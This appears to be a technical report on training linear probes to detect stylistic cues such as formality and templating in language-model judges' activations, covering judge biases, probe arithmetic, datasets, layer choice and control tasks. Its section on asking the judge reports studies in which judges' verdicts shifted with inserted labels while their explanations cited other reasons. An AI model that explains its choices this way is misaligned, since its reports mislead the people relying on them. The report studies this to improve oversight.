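# Linear probes for stylistic cues in language-model judges: how they are trained and how to tell what they detect

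## Language-model judges, surface cues and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. It tests whether those numbers carry information about a given property of the input. Some probes are trained on the activations of judges, which are language models that score or compare texts. A judge's verdict can change when only the surface of a text changes, such as its tone, length or layout, and researchers train probes to detect these stylistic cues in the judge's activations. Such a probe is easy to train, but it is much harder to establish what it detects and whether the judge's verdict depends on it.

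### What a judge does

Judges do three kinds of work. Some score a single answer, say from 1 to 10. Some read two answers to the same question and name the better one. Others supply the reward in training, the number that another model learns to raise. Developers often use a reward model for this last job: a language model whose text output they have replaced by a single number r. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning two rewards into a comparison. The probability that answer 1 is preferable to answer 2 is

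sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Rewards of 2 and 1, for example, give answer 1 a probability of 0.73. If the reward rises with length or with the number of paragraphs, the model being trained can learn to write longer answers with more paragraphs, whether or not they are better.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) shows how much tone can change a judge's choice. Its tone test has 150 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. One question asks for the total price of a $100 blue car and a red car that costs 40% less. The angry version of the answer opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" but still reaches the correct total of $160. When the clearer answer had an emotional tone, a typical judge's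 rate of choosing it fell from 99% to 42%. The judges in this result were typed decision models, most of them language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option instead of text. Tone also biased the ordinary language-model judges from 2026 in the same tests, although the order of the answers, which strongly affected two judges from 2024, hardly affected them.

Tone may not account for all of this effect, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. The two answers differed mainly in clarity and coherence, and an angry or fearful answer may well be less clear, so a judge that preferred the other answer may have been partly right.

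Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had a language model restate each one in other styles, such as wordier, grander or more confident. Human annotators found the scientific substance intact in about 93% of the pairs they sampled. Restyling still changed 4.6% of the top five ideas and 15.9% of the top thirty, though some of those changes may come from the few rewrites that altered the substance.

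A preference for a cue is not necessarily an error, because people may share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares models with human raters. In its tests, reward models and other judges chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and across all the cues they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

### Why not ask the judge?

Many judges write a short explanation with their verdict, and the easiest way to look for a bias is to read it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether this works. They gave two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they inserted a sentence about each text, for example that it dated from 2025 or from 1950, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of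 the 100 question pairs when it was labelled "new" and in 42 when it was labelled "old", so at least 30 verdicts must have changed with the labels. Both judges' explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness, and none mentioned a label.

The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges with six kinds of label. Most judges again mentioned most labels rarely or never, but the results were less uniform than the title suggests. On the stories, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" author labels moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 percentage points, and 13% of its explanations referred to education. On the factual questions, the same model mentioned the date labels in 57% of its explanations, and Gemma-3-27B did so in 46%. Both models' choices still shifted by more than 30 points.

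Qwen3-235B mentioned the ethnicity labels in 46% of its explanations on the factual questions, but its choices moved by only 3 points. A judge's explanation can therefore leave out a label that swayed its choice or mention one that had little effect.

The judges' silence about the labels should be interpreted cautiously. The prompts asked for only a brief reason, which leaves most things out. The rate of mention covers all explanations, including the many for verdicts that the label did not change, where there was no influence to report. The prompts also listed the choice before the reason, so a judge that followed this order had already chosen when it began to explain. The cues were labels about the author or the date, not features of the writing, so the results apply to style only by analogy. Newer judges may also mention cues more often. Lukassen and colleagues print an explanation in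 which Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions an inserted claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, sets it aside and chooses the other, but a single example can't establish a rate.

Even so, a judge's explanation of its verdict is a poor way to find a bias. Reward models give no explanation, only a number. Changing a cue and checking whether the verdict changes is much more reliable, but it requires a second version of the text that differs only in the cue, which may not exist for a new answer. It also doesn't show how the model gets from the text to the verdict. Researchers study the model's activations to find out, and because they hope to detect a cue in a new answer without a second version.

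### Layers, token positions and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vector there and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors at earlier positions. It adds this update to the vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In this report, "activation" means the vector for one token at one layer.

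Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that often serves as a judge in this research, has 32 layers, each of which produces an activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, for every token. A judging prompt of 500 tokens therefore produces 16,000 activations, and anyone who trains a probe must choose which to use. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used the last token's activation at every layer. This is a natural choice because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes the next token, here the score, from that position.

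### The probe

A linear probe takes an activation h and returns a probability p that the cue is present:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for texts with the cue and low for texts without it.

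Suppose activations had only two entries and training for formality gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A formal text with h = (1.5, 0.5) gets w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p = 0.82. A casual text with h = (0.5, 1.5) gets 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, so p = 0.18. Only movement along w changes p. Adding (1, 2) to the formal text's activation leaves p at 0.82 because (1, 2) is at right angles to w. The probe therefore measures its cue along the direction of w, called the cue direction. Below, v is the vector of length 1 in this direction.

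Three further terms recur throughout the literature:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h by h + αv, where the experimenter chooses the strength α.
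- Ablation removes a direction from the activations while the model runs, replacing h by h − (v·h)v.

In the example, steering the formal text with α = −1.34 lowers p from 0.82 to 0.18. After ablation, w·h is zero for every text, so the probe returns 0.27 for all of them. Both results follow from the probe's arithmetic, so they are not yet evidence about the judge. The experiment is to run the remaining layers on the altered activation and see whether the verdict changes.

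### Decodable, influential, used

A probe can find a cue that the judge did not rely on. Three separate claims are involved, and they need different evidence.

A cue is *decodable* if a probe can detect it in the activations of texts outside its training set. Xu and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.97 for a probe that distinguishes original answers from versions with an unfavourable cue, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer. The probe could tell them apart even when the cue had not changed the judge's score. This is possible because the judge processes the whole text, and its activations can carry much information that does not affect the score.

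A direction is *causally influential* if changing the activations along it changes the verdict. Xu and colleagues tested this by steering. When they added a cue direction to the activations for unaltered answers, the scores moved as they do when the cue is in the text. Subtracting it from the activations for answers with the cue brought the scores back close to their original level. Because a judge might react to any sufficiently large disturbance, the effect must be compared with that of a random direction. Random directions of the same length shifted the scores by at most a tenth as much.

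The strongest claim is that the judge *used* the direction to reach a particular verdict. Steering does not establish this, because the experimenter chooses how far to push the activations. Xu and colleagues looked for the strength that moved the scores most while at least 93% of the outputs stayed valid and the ranking of the answers was preserved well enough. A cue in an actual text may move the activations much less along the same direction, or it may affect the score in another way. To show use, one would have to measure the shift that the cue causes in that run, cancel only that shift, and find that the verdict changes back. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only "interventional sufficiency", meaning that moving the activations along the direction is enough to change the scores, but the judge may not normally reach its scores that way.

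All three claims also depend on the direction representing the cue, which training does not guarantee because it favours any feature that predicts the labels. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry activation tracks formality and the second tracks length, and the training data contain only long formal texts, at (1, 1), and short casual ones, at (0, 0). With b = −0.5, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the two groups perfectly, each with an AUROC of 1, although the first detects formality and the second detects length. They would give different classifications only for texts whose formality and length don't match, such as a short formal text at (1, 0), and the data contain none.

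Steering does not reveal the mistake either. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, steering along (0, 1) will raise its scores, and a researcher who believes this is the formality direction will attribute the increase to formality. Comparing the probe with one trained on arbitrary labels (its selectivity) shows how much it could have learned by memorising, but separating formality from length requires texts in which the two vary independently.

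## How a probe for a stylistic cue is trained

To train a formality probe, a researcher collects formal and casual versions of the same answers, runs the judge on them, stores its activations and fits a classifier to separate the two groups. Most mistakes happen before the fitting, when the labels also reflect something other than formality.

No published study appears to have trained a formality probe on a judge's activations. The closest work is by Xu and colleagues, whose seven cue types include tone and length. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, trained probes on judges' activations but labelled answers as good or bad, not as formal or casual. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) studies informal language with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. The steps below therefore come from related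 work, including two studies of probes for grammaticality. They use formality as the running example and cover templating where it needs different treatment.

### Defining the cue

Formality needs a definition that a rewriter can follow and a checker can apply. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) divides formal register into six components that are rarer in colloquial English, including Latinate vocabulary, hedges such as "perhaps" and connecting words such as "however". *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of formality. Informal text has slang, emojis or errors. Casual text is grammatical but uses contractions and addresses the reader directly, as in "Hey, I'm not sure what happened, but it was quite weird." Formal text has hedges, passives and nouns in place of verbs, as in "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains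 unclear."

The choice of formality levels affects what the probe can detect. Spelling mistakes may be enough to separate informal from casual text, while hedges may be enough to separate casual from formal text. A researcher might call both probes "formality probes" even though their directions may be quite different.

Style also varies with subject matter, which makes a cue harder to define. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, responses about topical traits such as "democratic" or "life expectancy" contained roughly 60% more long words than responses about vaguer traits, whatever the context. If a researcher collects formal and casual texts separately, the two sets will probably cover different topics, and a probe that detects only topic will score well. Contrast pairs prevent this because every topic appears equally often under both labels.

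Templating is harder to define for a single text, because a layout becomes a template only when it is reused. A probe receives one activation at a time, so it can at best detect layouts from its training set or features that templates tend to share. A templating probe therefore needs many templates for training and others held out for testing.

### What each source of labels lets in

Human ratings are the most direct source of labels. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, describe an earlier set of nearly 5,000 sentences from Yahoo Answers that people had rated from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). Ratings capture degrees of formality and don't require anyone to rewrite sentences. But the sentences aren't paired, so the labels can correlate with topic and genre. When Rao and Tetreault applied a classifier trained on these ratings to sentences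 about entertainment and relationships, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with human judgments. Training on 5,000 new ratings from each of the two domains raised the correlation to 0.56.

Parallel corpora solve the topic problem. Rao and Tetreault's corpus, GYAFC, has about 110,000 pairs, each an informal sentence from Yahoo Answers and a more formal rewrite by a paid worker. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story" became "You have to consider both sides of the story." Of the rewrites they inspected by hand, 47% paraphrased a phrase, 46% changed capital letters, 40% changed punctuation and 12% expanded a contraction. A probe could therefore do well on this corpus by detecting little more than capitals and full stops. Length is a smaller concern, because Rao and Tetreault count slightly more words in the formal sentences and Yu and colleagues count slightly fewer, and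 both differences are under one word.

The larger problem is that the workers made each sentence more formal than the original, but not necessarily formal. Yu and colleagues found that a conventional classifier classified 91.1% of GYAFC's "formal" sentences as formal, while GPT-4o, using their stricter definition, classified 98 of a sample of 1,000 as formal. The GPT-4o result depends on that definition and on how GPT-4o interpreted it, but three human annotators also found that the corpus mixes casual and formal language. A probe trained on GYAFC is probably best described as separating sloppy writing from tidied-up writing.

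A researcher can ask a model to rewrite sentences in properly formal language. Yu and colleagues built a dataset called 3LF this way, using GPT-4o to rewrite the sentences and people to revise its output at every stage. It contains 1,500 sentences at each of three levels of formality. The formal sentences average 80 characters and the informal ones 49, so a probe trained on them could detect length instead of formality. Formal hedges can also change the content, since "it appears that an event occurred" claims less than "an event occurred".

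3LF does avoid another leak, in which a probe detects a model's writing habits instead of formality. This can happen when the casual half of each pair is a person's original and the formal half is a model's rewrite. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite casual sentences into both formal and informal versions, so the same model wrote both. A formality probe should use those two versions, or pair the formal rewrites with casual originals that the model has paraphrased without changing their style.

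The simplest way to add templating is to insert a fixed string, such as a stock opening sentence. This leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, which rewriting can't guarantee. But the labels then also correlate with the string's exact wording, its position and the added length, so the probe may learn those instead. Inserting an ordinary sentence of similar length at the same place in the negative example removes the correlations with position and length, but only varying the string reduces the correlation with wording. A multiple-choice frame needs more care because fitting an answer into it usually means rewriting the answer, which brings back the problems of rewriting.

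### Checking the pairs and running the judge

A rewrite may unintentionally change the content. Yu and colleagues give the informal fragment "unless it's with the wrong man", which has no main clause, so anyone who turns it into a formal sentence has to supply one. In *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, Babakov and colleagues (2023) dropped pairs of formal and informal sentences whose formality had hardly changed, according to a classifier, and rewrote by hand those whose meaning had drifted. They also extracted the important details of each formal sentence, which makes it possible to check whether a paraphrase keeps them.

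Rao and Tetreault had people rate formality, fluency and preservation of meaning on three separate scales. The same ratings would suit a judge probe. Fluency matters because an answer full of typing errors is worse as well as less formal, and the judge may represent the difference in quality more strongly than the difference in tone. When a question has a factual answer, someone should also check that both versions give it. If a formality classifier selects the pairs automatically, its mistakes become part of the definition of formality used to train the probe.

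Each version then goes into the complete judging prompt, with the same question and scoring instructions for every version. The probe is therefore trained on the model's activations while it is judging, which may differ from its activations when it reads the text alone. Researchers can choose different instructions. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, compared four prompt templates, including one that asks for separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and factuality. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the judge's.

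In Llama-3.1-8B, one token position yields 131,072 activation values per answer across all the layers, and a prompt may have hundreds of positions. To save storage, most studies keep only one position or an average over positions.

### Choosing the token and the layer

The last token of the prompt can draw on all the earlier text. It is also usually the same word, such as "Rating:", whatever the answer was, so any difference between two last-token activations must come from earlier in the prompt. The last token of the answer is riskier to use because formal answers tend to end with a full stop and informal ones with an exclamation mark or no punctuation, so a probe at that position can end up detecting only the punctuation.

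Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, ran into this problem when probing single sentences. They subtracted each token type's average activation from every activation at a token of that type, which removes the part due to the token's identity. They also fitted probes just before the point where a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical twin begin to differ in grammaticality. A probe should do no better than chance there, and theirs stayed within about three percentage points of it. A templating probe allows a stricter check when the inserted string comes at the end. The activations before the string are then identical in both versions, so any above-chance accuracy there points to a bug in the data.

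The alternative is to average the activations over the m tokens of the answer:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) / m.

Averaging over tokens suits formality because cues such as contractions and slang are scattered through a text. It works less well for a short template, because a ten-token stock opening makes up only a fiftieth of the average in a 500-token answer. Later tokens may still carry some trace of the opening through attention.

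Averaging can also discard information about word order. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* that two passages with the same function words in different orders become indistinguishable once a model averages their tokens. This is strictly true only if each token's vector ignores its neighbours. Activations depend on context, so they already contain some information about order, but their average can't contain more information than the full set of vectors.

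Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting a probe at each one and comparing the results. *LUMOS* (2026), which probes models for knowledge of correct answers, fits its probes at the last token and picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set separate from the training and test data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also varies the token position, fitting a probe for every combination of layer and token after the instruction. It then runs the selected probe on the test data only once.

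The separate development set matters because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose no layer of Llama-3.1-8B carried any information about formality. On 100 test texts, half of them formal, each layer's probe would average 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 32 independent probes would reach about 60%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes are not independent. Trying several token positions increases it. Scoring the chosen probe on fresh texts removes the inflation.

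### Fitting the probe

Three methods of fitting are common. All produce a weighted sum w·h and a threshold, but they choose w differently.

Logistic regression looks for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, minimise

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²,

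where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ is the probe's output, sigmoid(w·hᵢ + b). The last term is the L2 penalty. It charges for large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength α on the development set.

The penalty is necessary because the probe has more weights than training examples. 3LF has 3,000 formal and informal sentences, while a Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 entries, each with its own weight. A linear classifier can then almost always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, and without a penalty its weights would grow without limit. *LUMOS* also rescales each entry to the same spread before fitting, so that the penalty doesn't restrict entries with small values more than others.

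The difference of class means needs no optimisation. If μ₁ is the average activation of the formal texts and μ₀ that of the casual texts, then

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

Li and Kim use this method and call it mass-mean probing. With contrast pairs, w is also the average difference within pairs, so whatever the two halves of a pair share cancels out. Placing the threshold halfway between the means gives b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

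Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this difference for correlations between entries:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together among texts with the same label. The probe's threshold is again halfway between the class means if the classes are equally common.

A small example shows why the correction can change the direction. Let the casual texts average (0, 0) and the formal texts (2, 1). Suppose that both entries also rise with the length of the text, so that within each class they have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The difference of means gives w = (2, 1). For LDA, the inverse of Σ is

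Σ⁻¹ = (1 / 0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

which gives w = (3.33, −1.67), the same direction as (2, −1). The two directions are 53 degrees apart. LDA gives the second entry a negative weight although formal texts have more of it, because that entry is more useful as a measure of length, which the probe can then partly subtract from the first entry.

A long casual text might have h = (1.2, 1.6). Its score along (2, 1), measured from the midpoint (1, 0.5), is 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5, so the difference of means wrongly classifies it as formal. Its score along (2, −1), measured from the same midpoint, is 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.7, so LDA correctly classifies it as casual. If both classes follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.89 for the difference of means and 0.94 for LDA.

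LDA is still sensitive to length in this example. Raising both entries by 1 moves a text by 33% of the distance between the class means along LDA's direction, compared with 60% along the other direction. LDA also corrects only for variation within the classes, so it can't correct for length when every formal text is long and every casual text is short.

The covariance matrix of a 4,096-entry activation has about 8.4 million distinct values, and when estimated from 3,000 texts it has no inverse. Researchers usually add a constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. A very large constant turns LDA back into the difference of means. With classes of equal size, the direction found by logistic regression also approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. With plenty of normally distributed data and almost no penalty, it approaches the LDA direction. Tuning α therefore also changes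 how far the probe corrects for correlations.

The corrected directions often work better for detection, but the difference of means is easier to interpret for steering, because adding it moves the average casual activation exactly onto the average formal one. In the example, steering along (2, −1) would lower the second entry, even though that entry is higher in formal texts.

### Splitting the data and testing on new material

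All versions of an answer must go into the same split (training, development or test). If the formal version of an answer about tax is in the training set and the casual version is in the test set, a probe that has learned to label that answer's content as formal will get the test example wrong, and the score will be too low. If each set instead contains a formal rewrite of the answer, the same memorisation will produce a correct label and the score will be too high. GYAFC's test sentences have four rewrites each, so a careless random split could easily separate them. The researcher should therefore assign source texts to splits before adding their versions. Averages for centring and rescaling must also come from the training set alone.

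Splitting the data by source text still leaves the same topics, rewriter and wordings in both the training and test sets. One could train a formality probe on GYAFC's entertainment pairs and test it on the relationship pairs, or train it on GPT-4o's rewrites and test it on human rewrites. For templating, the test set should contain entire templates that the training set lacks. In a related prediction task, Xu and colleagues compared a linear projection with a more flexible method built from many decision trees. The flexible method did better on familiar domains, with an AUROC of 0.93 on development data, but worse on an unseen domain.

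Wang and colleagues provide a good example of the whole procedure. They took 50,000 sentences from general text and damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A language model judged about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences to be ungrammatical, so most but not all of the labels were right. Wang and colleagues used this artificial data to choose the layer and the penalty, then tested the probes on sentences whose grammaticality people had judged or designed. Few natural errors look like shuffled words, yet the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own sentence probabilities did.

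They also tested the probes on pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one was plausible, where the probes should fail. The probes did much worse than sentence probability at identifying the plausible sentence, which suggests that they were not simply detecting odd sentences. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on English, transferred only partly to six other languages, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.74.

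A single probe can also score well by chance. Li and Kim refitted each probe 100 times on random subsets and compared the results with probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted a success only if the real probes were significantly better and led by at least 5%. Passing this test doesn't rule out simpler explanations, so *LLMs Encode Their Failures* adds a baseline that uses only a prompt's word count.

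### Where style is readable

Evidence from encoders, which turn a text into vectors for comparison instead of writing a continuation, casts doubt on whether a search over layers can show where a model processes style. Such a search might work if style were readable at only a few layers. Kulumba and colleagues studied three encoders fine-tuned to recognise whether two academic passages have the same authors. They had the same starting model, data and training objective but compared passages differently. One averaged all token vectors first, while the others compared tokens or pairs of tokens directly.

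Linear probes predicted stylistic features such as word length, capitalisation, punctuation and the frequency of function words from the averaged activations at each layer. They were trained on 10,000 passages and tested on 2,000. The same features were readable at the same layers almost equally well in all three models, and an off-the-shelf encoder without this fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. The best-predicted feature was average word length, for which the probes explained about 58% of the variance (R² ≈ 0.58) in all four models.

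The models still performed very differently. The encoder that averaged its tokens had a matching passage among its top 20 results 12% of the time, while the one that compared single tokens had one 49% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with those from a passage by the right authors, the averaging model recovered the correct ranking from about layer 10, and the other two from layers 15 and 16. The probes had shown no such difference. The layer with the best probe score is therefore a good place to detect a cue, but the model may not use the cue there.

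These encoders are small, read text in both directions and aren't used as judges, so the layer numbers will not carry over to a judge. The features included hedges and connecting words, but not formality as a whole. The separation between what a probe can read and what the model uses is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on specific layers.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, looked for style directions without labels. They sampled 30 answers to the same prompt from a model and averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the 30 averages varied most. To name a direction, they steered the model both ways along it and had another language model describe the difference in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

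Eight people had separately listed the style controls they would want for each prompt. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the automatic names matched one of these requests. The matching was loose enough to accept "snarkiness" for "sarcasm", and this percentage, the method's precision, fell steadily as Mallavarapu and Gu made the matching stricter. The same analysis of text embeddings instead of the model's activations had a precision of 38.4%, and its directions mostly tracked length and vocabulary. The method failed on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where precision was 35.3% and the main directions reflected structure and formatting more than style.

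Style may still be readable in DeepSeek-7B-Chat despite the failure. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and style may lie along a lower-variance direction that Mallavarapu and Gu did not examine. Labelled pairs can reveal such a direction. The successes also call for caution, because the method did not control for length or formatting, and a direction named "formality" might partly track either. The method is an easy and useful way to find candidate cues, but each candidate would still need contrast pairs.

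### Changing the output format

Some judges are asked for ratings and others for yes-or-no answers, and the format can change the judgment. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rates the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar. This leaves open whether a formality probe trained under one format would work under the other.

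A probe on the answer's own tokens gives the same output under both formats if the answer comes before the scoring instruction, as the texts do in Feldhus and colleagues' prompts, because the instruction can't affect the activations of earlier tokens. If the instruction comes first, the outputs can differ. With a last-token probe, they can differ in either order, since the last token always comes after the instruction.

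Feldhus and colleagues traced the connections that most affected the verdict in five models. They found that ratings and yes-or-no verdicts shared components in the middle and later layers, then used separate components near the output. For grammaticality judgments in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, 9 only ratings and 5 only yes-or-no verdicts. This suggests fitting a last-token probe before the final layers.

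However, the shared components do not guarantee transfer. Feldhus and colleagues copied these components' activations from a prompt with a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt that the model would normally answer "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped at least 99% of the verdicts on four of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it flipped 97% for sentence similarity but about 1% for logical entailment and for restaurant and business reviews. They attribute most failures to the format-specific output stage but acknowledge that the copied pattern might itself depend on the format.

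Their steering results support the same conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction from grammaticality ratings raised the average rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94. A direction from yes-or-no similarity judgments, added to a similarity-rating prompt, lowered the average from 2.86 to 2.08. With yes-or-no directions, none of the five models showed the clear rise in ratings that directions from another rating task had produced.

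All these directions represent the verdict, which the model has to turn into a particular output word. It doesn't have to do this with formality, so a formality direction may well carry over better between formats, but nobody seems to have tested this. A test could fit the probe under one format, apply it unchanged under the other, and report both accuracy and AUROC. If the new format adds the same amount to w·h for every text, the AUROC will stay the same while accuracy may fall to chance, and a new threshold will fix the probe. If the AUROC falls too, the old direction no longer separates the texts as well, and the probe needs training data from both formats.

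## Accuracy, selectivity and text-only baselines

A formality probe that classifies 95% of new answers correctly may be detecting formality, length or punctuation, or it may have memorised topics and templates that appear in both the training and the test data. Even a probe that detects only formality shows less about the judge than its accuracy suggests, because formality is a property of the text in the prompt.

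### The cue is already in the text

A person can tell whether an answer is formal by reading it, and a program can often classify it correctly by counting contractions and slang. If the judge's activations preserve the answer in any form, a classifier powerful enough to recover the answer from them can also detect its formality.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this observation into a theorem. They measure how much the activations R reveal about a label T by their mutual information:

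I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, which is 1 bit if formal and casual texts are equally common. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A model computes its activations from the text S by a fixed procedure, which can't add information about the label, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). There are countably many texts but a continuum of possible vectors, so two different texts will almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, a lookup table could therefore map the activations back to the text, which makes I(T; R) equal to I(T; S).

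Pimentel and colleagues proved that, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic, the activations of BERT, an encoder, have as much mutual information with a linguistic property as the text itself does. The proof relies only on different texts having different activations, so it should also hold for the last token of a judging prompt. By this measure, every layer of a judge, even one with random weights, contains as much information about formality as the text does. A probe is therefore not needed to show that the activations contain information about formality.

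The theorem also goes against the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's average log loss can't fall below H(T | R), so the best-performing probe, however complex, gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues see "no difference" between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the property in the activations.

The usual reply is that mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Nobody could build the lookup table, and the judge's next layer could not use it. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. Restricting the probe is a crude version of one. A linear probe tests whether a single weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough. This restriction is sensible because the judge's later layers also begin by taking weighted sums of those entries.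 Linear decodability is therefore more informative than decodability by an arbitrary classifier, although it still doesn't show that any layer computes that particular sum.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction directly. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. Ease of extraction is then the number of bits she must send him. In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any help from the activations, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, and a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue. The total is

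L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the labels after the first t₁, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct label.

Suppose Alice sends 1,600 formality labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits. If formality is easy to read, the probe may already be good after 100 texts and need 0.3 bits for each remaining label, for a total of 550 bits. If it is harder to read, the later blocks may take 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 830. Both probes could end up with the same accuracy, but the second needed far more data to reach it.

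### Control tasks

Because even a linear probe can memorise thousands of labels, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set out to measure how much of a probe's score memorising could explain. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and with ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. Their control task has four steps:

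1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in the training and test sentences alike. "Run" might become a preposition everywhere, whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the random tags.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test sentences and subtract it from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

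The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. This works on new sentences because most words recur. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer ones, which pass the activation through a layer of nonlinear units before classifying it. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent for accuracy and percentage points for selectivity:

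| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The real accuracies are nearly identical, but the large multilayer probe could have reached most of its score by remembering each word's usual tag. The probe can do almost as well on tags that ELMo can't represent, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, though the table doesn't show that the probe relied on memory.

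Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can rely on it more.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with description length. On the first layer, a larger multilayer probe classified 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random ones correctly, but the online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On ELMo's input layer, where vectors don't yet depend on the sentence, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. Description length separates rules from memorised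 lists better than accuracy does, but it doesn't identify the rule. If text length is easier to read from the activations than formality, a dataset in which the two are correlated will have a short code because of text length.

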